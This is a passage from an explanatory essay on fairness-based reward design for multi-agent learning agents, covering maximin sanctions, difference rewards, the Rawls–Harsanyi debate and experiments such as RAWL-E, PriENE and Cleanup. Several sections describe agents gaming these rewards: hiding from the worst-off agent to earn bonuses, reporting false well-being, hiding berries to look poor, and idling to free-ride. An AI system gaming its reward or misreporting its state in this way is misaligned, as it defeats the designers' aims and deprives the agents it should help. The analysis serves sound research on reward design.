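Comparing the states before and after an agent's action assumes that the action caused the difference, but this assumption fails when several agents act at once. If Tall throws Short a berry worth ten days while another agent destroys food worth fifteen, the minimum falls, and Tall receives the same penalty as the agent that destroyed the food.

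Agents can also collect bonuses for other agents' generosity. Suppose Tall and the fourth agent each have a berry, Short is at 20 days, and everyone gets the same sanction for the change in the minimum. With RAWL-E's rewards, and leaving out the daily loss of health, Tall's immediate reward is:

| | The fourth agent throws | The fourth agent eats |
|---|---|---|
| Tall throws | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tall eats | 1.2 | 0.8 |

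Each would like the other to do the throwing. This is Chicken again, from a sanction that worked well for a single helper.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask how to turn one score for a whole system into a separate reward for each agent, so that agents pursuing their own rewards raise the common score. They give the tragedy of the commons as an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A common answer is the difference reward, which depends on the difference between the minimum across agents that resulted from everyone's actions and the minimum that would have resulted if the agent being rewarded had done nothing and the others had acted as they did.

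If Tall eats while the fourth agent throws, the difference is now 0 and Tall gets 0.8. If both throw, Short reaches 40 days instead of 30, so the difference is positive and Tall gets 0.9. Throwing is the better choice for Tall in both columns.

However, when the minimum is used, the helpers' differences may not add up to the actual rise. If the third agent has 25 days instead of 45 and both helpers throw to Short, the minimum rises from 20 to 25. Either throw alone would have achieved this, so each helper's difference is 0. If Short and the third agent both have 20 days and each gets one berry, the minimum rises by 10. It would not have risen if either throw had been missing, so each helper's difference is the full 10.

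A designer who wants the agents' credits to add up to the total gain can use the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. It gives each helper 2.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. But computing it exactly requires working out the minimum for every subset of the agents, or 1,024 subsets for a group of ten. It also rewards wasted actions, such as the second throw in the first case, which did not raise the minimum. The difference reward correctly gives Tall no reason to make that throw.

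Difference rewards need the same prediction as the comparison with doing nothing, and they have the same weakness when tanks leak. Using the prediction as a potential would restore the guarantee that shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it would also bring back the selfish equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues score each robot's contribution without using predictions. They train teams of two to four simulated robots, and a model that handles images and text compares the camera views of two robots and judges which contributed more to the team. It judges each pair in both orders to reduce bias, and a standard statistical model then turns the judgments into a score for each robot. They show mathematically that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

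In that analysis, though, the scores converge on the model's assessment, which may be wrong. The scores are also relative, so if all four robots neglect the worst-off equally, they all get the same positive score. And because Wang and colleagues use the scores as a potential that is set to zero at the end, the method helps robots pursue the team's reward without changing it, which suits a team whose reward already measures the right thing.

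### Seeing everyone

Comparing the states before and after an action requires knowing how every agent is doing. RAWL-E's foragers have this information, but agents in larger environments often see only their surroundings, as in the five-agent gathering experiment.

Leaving a few members out of a group changes its average fairly little, but the minimum may depend on a single agent. If Short is out of view, the visible minimum can jump from 20 days to 45. An agent rewarded by comparing what it sees before and after a move therefore earns a bonus for moving out of sight of the worst-off agent.

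The program can limit each comparison to agents that are visible both before and after the action. That removes the bonus, but an agent still avoids later penalties by staying away. The program could also remember Short's last known well-being and subtract a day at each step, but this estimate becomes wrong if Short eats or dies out of sight.

Noisy estimates also lead to undeserved sanctions. Suppose four agents all have 20 days, and each reading is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lowest reading is 15 unless all four are high, so the program underestimates the minimum 15 times out of 16. Between two such sets of readings, the minimum appears to change about 12% of the time, and each time an agent is sanctioned even though the true minimum is still 20.

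Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest replacing exact knowledge with a probability distribution over what others might value. The agent doesn't need to know how many others there are. One version bases its reward on the worst case among all possibilities with a probability above zero. This is so cautious that a single one-in-a-million possibility can decide what the agent does.

A central program could also measure the minimum and send it to everyone. Wolpert and Tumer allow this even in systems with little central communication, provided that all agents receive the same message. The minimum is enough to compute a sanction, but Tall can't use it to decide whom to throw a berry to unless the message also identifies the worst-off agent. That agent may have reasons to keep its position private.

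If the agents report their own well-being, the system depends on their honesty. Wolpert and Tumer see no need for mechanisms that elicit honesty, because their designer decides what each agent wants. That reasoning fails when different people bring their own agents into a shared environment. If an agent with 60 days left reports 5, the system treats it as the worst-off, and its neighbours then earn their bonuses by feeding it.

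## What does protecting the worst-off cost everyone else?

When Tall throws a berry to the worst-off agent, another agent doesn't eat it. Maximin sets no limit on how many berries the others may have to give up, and the economist John Harsanyi considered that reason enough to reject it.

### Fifty points or one

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a society of two people with some spare resources that it can't divide. It could use them to teach higher mathematics to a gifted person who longs to learn it, or to train a severely disabled person who would gain very little, perhaps the ability to tie their shoelaces. Suppose their well-being is now (90, 10) and the choice is between (140, 10) and (90, 11). Maximin picks the second, so the group forgoes 50 points to gain 1. Harsanyi objects that maximin would give the same answer however small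 the gain and however many people lost by it.

In another of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thinks maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, but this depends on identifying the worst-off person before anyone acts. If we compare outcomes by remaining life, the untreated patient soon dies in either case, so the minimum is about the same and leximin gives the drug to the healthier patient. RAWL-E also recomputes the minimum after each action, so this example is a weaker objection to it than the mathematics example.

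Rawls knew that his principle had such implications and accepted them. He appealed to Kant's requirement that people treat each other as ends and not only as means. On this view, a society that refuses to help someone because others would gain more is using that person as a means. Harsanyi replies that using people means using their bodies or abilities, not refusing them something they had no prior claim to. He adds that the argument would also count against maximin, which sacrifices one person's important need to another's trivial one. The argument looks weaker still in the berry world, where the rule uses Tall's work to feed Short.

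Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", so it doesn't tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a national health service has to make the doctor's choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and that Rawls never explained at what number of people the principles of morality change. Whoever is right, Rawls's reply doesn't help designers of learning agents, because a group like four foragers on a grid is too small for a macro principle to apply.

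### The argument from risk

Defenders of maximin can also ask what people would choose if they might turn out to be the worst-off themselves. Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to choose only by the worst possible outcome. Someone who always did so would turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way, and could never cross a street.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls recommended maximin as a rule for choices under uncertainty only under three conditions:

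1. People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The minimum that maximin secures is acceptable, and they care relatively little about gaining more.
3. The alternatives could lead to outcomes they could not accept.

The flight to Chicago doesn't meet the first two conditions, because people know roughly how rarely planes crash and the man in the example cares a great deal about the better job. Rawls later said that the second and third conditions matter most. In the berry world, the third condition holds when the worst-off agent is about to starve, but not when it has 90 days left. The argument from risk therefore supports keeping the worst-off agent above a fixed floor better than it supports raising the minimum forever.

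Rawls kept this rule for risky choices separate from maximin as a standard of fair distribution, and in 1974 he defended the standard without relying on the rule. The other main defence is that nobody who loses ends up worse off than the person who gains would otherwise have been, which doesn't involve risk either. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions. If he is right, experiments with learning agents can't settle the dispute.

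Experiments can show how often the dispute between maximin and utilitarianism matters. Harsanyi believed the two recommend much the same thing in most situations. He accepted maximin as an approximation for practical questions such as income tax, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons between people. A designer who can tell which agent is worst off, but not how much a berry is worth to each agent, has the same reason to use it.

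### Measuring the loss

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), measure what a fair allocation costs the group as the share of total welfare that it gives up:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair allocation) / highest possible total

*Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) uses the same definition.

Protecting the worst-off can greatly reduce the total when agents differ in how much they get out of a resource. Suppose Tall and Short have ten berries to divide and no other food. A berry keeps Tall alive for ten days but Short for only one, because Short's health runs down ten times as fast. Giving all ten to Tall produces a total of 100 days. Maximin gives one berry to Tall and nine to Short, so Tall lives 10 days and Short lives 9. The total falls to 19 days, a price of fairness of 81%. With a floor of 5 days instead, each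 gets five berries, the total is 55 days and the price of fairness is 45%.

If each berry is worth ten days to both agents, any division of the ten berries produces 100 days in total, so giving each agent five doesn't reduce the total.

By this definition the price can't be negative, because no allocation has a higher total than the highest possible one. But learning agents rarely reach that total, and researchers usually compare fair agents with selfish ones. That comparison can give a negative price, for instance if a protected agent survives and later produces something.

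Suppose again that only Tall can reach the tree, which yields a berry every five days. Each berry keeps either agent alive for ten more days. From day 35, a berry also ripens on the ground every five days, and only Short can find it. Short starts with 20 days to live. If Tall eats everything from the tree, Short dies on day 20 and nobody picks the ground berries. By day 100, the group has eaten 20 berries. If Tall gives Short two berries before day 20, Short lives long enough to pick 14 from the ground, and the group eats 34. Compared with selfishness, the price is (20 − 34) / 20, or −70%.

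Tall still eats two fewer berries than it otherwise would, unless Short makes up the loss. So helping can leave the helper worse off even when the group as a whole gains.

### Five societies of foragers

In the RAWL-E experiments, the minimum and the total both rose. Woodgate and Ajmeri give a less tidy picture in their test of PriENE, the method that averages sanctions for the total, the minimum and equality. Each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. They compared PriENE with egoists, which have no sanction, and with agents that follow a single principle, over 1,000 episodes:

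| Society | Fewest berries of any agent | Most berries of any agent | Total berries | Gini index | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 2.06 | 35.48 | 69.12 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Total (utilitarian) | 1.96 | 42.90 | 77.14 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Minimum (maximin) | 2.09 | 37.95 | 79.51 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Equality (egalitarian) | 3.23 | 29.28 | 65.82 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 35.00 | 78.64 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

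The maximin agents had the highest total, 15% above the egoists', but hardly raised the minimum, a result one might have expected from the utilitarians instead. The agents that aimed at equality raised the minimum by more than half, but their total was about 5% lower than the egoists'. PriENE raised the minimum by 36% and the total by 14%, and its best-off agent had only half a berry less than the best-off egoist. If these numbers hold up, PriENE protected the worst-off without reducing the group's total.

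Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report only means, with no measure of spread, so it is too early to rely on them. The 0.03-berry difference between the maximin agents and the egoists could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap of 0.87 between the two highest totals. Woodgate concludes that PriENE had higher fairness and sustainability than the single principles, which is a bit generous because PriENE came first only on the Gini index and episode length.

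### Why aiming at the minimum can miss it

Besides the bonuses that survivors can earn from a death, another reason may be that the maximin agents didn't aim at what the table measures. Their sanction depends on current well-being, while the table reports the berries each agent has accumulated by the end.

The maximin sanction also rarely rewards a throw, because a throw earns a bonus only if it raises the minimum. The equality sanction can reward a throw to any agent well below the average, so agents get more practice at giving berries away. A network may learn a habit from frequent rewards that it wouldn't learn from occasional ones, even if the occasional ones are closer to what the designer wants.

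The equality sanction may also explain the low total. If well-being includes the berries in an agent's bag, as in RAWL-E, then when an agent with 9 days picks a berry worth 10, the group's well-being changes from (2, 2, 5, 9) to (2, 2, 5, 19). The sum of the distances from the average rises from 10 to 24, so the agent is penalized for picking food. Leaving the berry doesn't directly help the others, because they can't collect that colour. Maximin doesn't penalize the agent for picking it, because the lowest well-being stays at 2.

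Longer episodes account for most of the maximin agents' higher total. They gathered berries only about 3% faster than the egoists, but their episodes lasted 12% longer. An episode ends when the last agent dies, so the last survivor lived longer, but the agent that died first may have gained nothing.

### Permanent cleaners and rotating shifts

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) got much closer to the minimum by optimising it directly, without sanctions for single actions. The main test was Cleanup, a game where ten agents receive a reward of 1 for each apple they gather. Apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and each use of the cleaning beam reduces the cleaner's reward by 1. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, so an agent does best if the others do it.

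In this experiment, a language model writes one program that controls all ten agents and revises it after seeing the results, so the agents themselves don't learn by trial and error. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as the researcher by rewriting the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and keeps a change if the score improves. Gallego set the score to either the agents' total return or the lowest return of any agent.

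| Model writing the program | Aim | Total return per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Minimum | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimum | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Total | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Minimum | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

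(Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, and it can fall below zero when some returns are negative. The rows for Gemini and Sonnet average two runs each, and the rows for Gemma are single runs.)

When the aim was the total, the programs gave some agents the permanent job of cleaning. The river stayed clean and the group did well, but the worst-off agent finished an episode of 1,000 steps about 200 below zero. When the aim was the minimum, the researcher added a fairness mechanism in all four runs with Gemini and Sonnet. In three of them it was a rota. An agent cleans when

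(its number + the number of completed shifts) mod 10 < the number of cleaners needed

With shifts of 50 steps and three cleaners, agent 0 cleans for the first three shifts, gathers apples for seven, and then starts again. Every agent cleans for 300 steps over the episode. In the fourth run, all the agents switched at the same time between cleaning and gathering, depending on how dirty the river was.

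The researcher's instructions for the two aims differed only in the score, and neither set mentioned rotation. But they did define the lowest return as a matter of justice for the worst-off agent, which is close to the idea of sharing the work.

For Gemini, the rota lowered the total by about 1%. Gallego concludes that there was no trade-off between efficiency and fairness here, and with only two runs per aim, a 1% loss is hard to tell from none. For Sonnet, the loss was 18%, which Gallego attributes to its difficulty in writing programs with complicated coordination. If so, the loss came from the search for a fair program rather than from fairness itself.

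Gemma's result supports the same conclusion. This smaller model achieved a 97% higher total when it aimed at the minimum than when it aimed at the total itself. The search for a high total must have got stuck, because it missed programs with higher totals that the other search found. Gallego suggests that aiming at the minimum pushed the researcher towards shared duties and separate apples for each agent, which a weak model could turn into a working program.

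In Cleanup, somebody must do an unpleasant job for the others' benefit. The second game, Gathering, has no such job. Its four agents share apples that grow back on a timer, and optimizing the total return was enough to bring equality to at least 0.96 and the lowest return to about 580. The programs divided the grid into territories, and Gallego saw no need for runs that optimized the lowest return.

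Equality alone would have been a poor guide in either game. When Gallego optimised only the model's instructions, one attempt to raise the minimum reward ended with every agent cleaning and none eating. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the total reward was −2.87 per step.

### Agents that can refuse

Gallego's single program leaves out the hardest part of the problem, as the paper acknowledges, because no agent can refuse its shift. With separate learners, an agent that skipped its 300 steps of cleaning could save up to 300 in reward and have time to gather more apples, while two other agents would still be cleaning during its shifts.

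An agent also gives up more to help when its neighbour is selfish. Suppose two agents have 60 days each, Short has 20, and a berry is worth ten days.

| | First agent | Second agent | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Both give one berry | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Only the first gives, twice | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Short does equally well in the last two rows, but the first agent loses twice as much when the second gives nothing. Maximin doesn't penalize this because it depends only on the lowest number. The first agent therefore has to keep giving until it is as badly off as Short.

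An older kind of reward shaping does take such neighbours into account. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), adapted a model from economics in which people dislike having less than others and, separately, dislike having more. Applied to well-being, the two penalties for agent i are

α × (the sum of what richer agents have above i) / (n − 1)

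β × (the sum of what i has above poorer agents) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of agents. The first resembles envy and the second guilt. At the start of the example, the first agent's guilt is 40β / 2 = 20β. Its first gift leaves it with 50 days, its neighbour with 60 and Short with 30. Guilt falls to 10β, but the agent now also feels 5α of envy. If α is more than twice β, the gift makes the penalty larger, and the agent gives nothing as long as its neighbour gives nothing. This protects the helper from exploitation, and Short pays for it.

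(Envy also lowers the reward of whoever is worst off. In a group with (2, 2, 5, 9), each agent at the bottom loses 3.3α, and it can reduce this loss by harming the others as well as by finding food.)

### Letting agents opt out

Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (2025), tested what happens when only some agents cooperate. Their agents can join a federation, which works roughly like this:

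1. Each agent trains a policy on its own reward.
2. The federation trains two more policies, one for the group's average reward and one for equality.
3. Members send their policies to the federation, which combines them with its own.
4. A penalty for differing from the federation's policies pulls each member towards them.

In three small games about scarce resources, when half of the agents were in the federation, these helpers earned more than the egoists who stayed out. This is encouraging because it means the helpers have no reason to leave. Total returns were highest when every agent joined.

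But Dong and colleagues decided who joined, so the experiment doesn't show whether a self-interested agent would choose to. It also doesn't explain why the outsiders earned less. In the published algorithm, all agents compute an improved policy, but the line that saves it applies only to members. If the code works the same way, the outsiders never learned anything, and we can learn little about selfishness from their low returns. Dong and colleagues have released the code, so someone could check. The federation also aims at the average and equality, and a member could do well in it while the worst-off agent does badly.

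Dong and colleagues' comparisons included IDQN-MIN, a learner based on the minimum reward. It failed to learn an efficient policy with three or five agents in either Cleanup or Harvest, a game about shared apples. Gallego's programs did well in Cleanup with the same kind of aim, so the aim alone can't explain the failure. If IDQN-MIN used the lowest reward at each step, it received very little guidance. Some agent almost always goes without an apple, which keeps the minimum at or below zero. Where cleaning carries a penalty of 1, as in Gallego's version, the minimum drops to −1 whenever anyone cleans.

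No one seems to have tested RAWL-E-style helpers alongside egoists yet. Each of Woodgate and Ajmeri's five societies contained only one type of agent, and they list mixed societies as future work. Gallego plans to let agents run different programs. Dong and colleagues say the field still needs a good measure of how far outsiders can exploit a federation's members.

### Staying poor and looking poor

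An agent that expects help may stop looking after itself. Suppose each of n agents can pick two berries in ten days, and a berry is worth 1 to whoever eats it and costs c in effort to pick. An agent that works and keeps its berries earns 2 − 2c. If it stops working and the others share everything equally, as maximin would have them do, it eats 2(n − 1)/n berries and pays nothing. Idleness is the better choice when

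2(n − 1)/n > 2 − 2c, so c > 1/n.

With two agents, an agent does better by staying idle if the effort of picking a berry exceeds half the berry's value. With ten agents, that threshold falls to a tenth. If every agent makes the same calculation, no berries get picked.

A floor gives agents less reason to idle. If the others guarantee an idle agent only the one berry it needs to survive ten days, idling is better for it than working only when c is above 0.5, regardless of group size. The idle agent survives but gives up the second berry it could have had by working.

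It is easier for an agent to pretend to be poor than to stay poor, at least where agents can hide what they own. An agent that hides every berry it receives keeps looking like the worst-off, so Tall can collect repeated bonuses for feeding it while the real minimum stays the same. One such agent can attract all the group's help, because the apparent minimum depends on whoever seems to have the least. If the ethical term were based on the average, the agent's false figure would count no more than anyone else's.

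A simulator can prevent this by reading every agent's health and berries directly. But idle and unlucky agents both have empty bags, so the designer can't distinguish them from these readings alone. The designer would also have to compare what each agent has with what it could have picked. An agent whose colour of berry is scarce would then qualify for help, while one that ignored a full bush would not. This comparison requires predicting what every agent could have picked, and it leaves the group with the harder decision of whether to let the idle agent starve.
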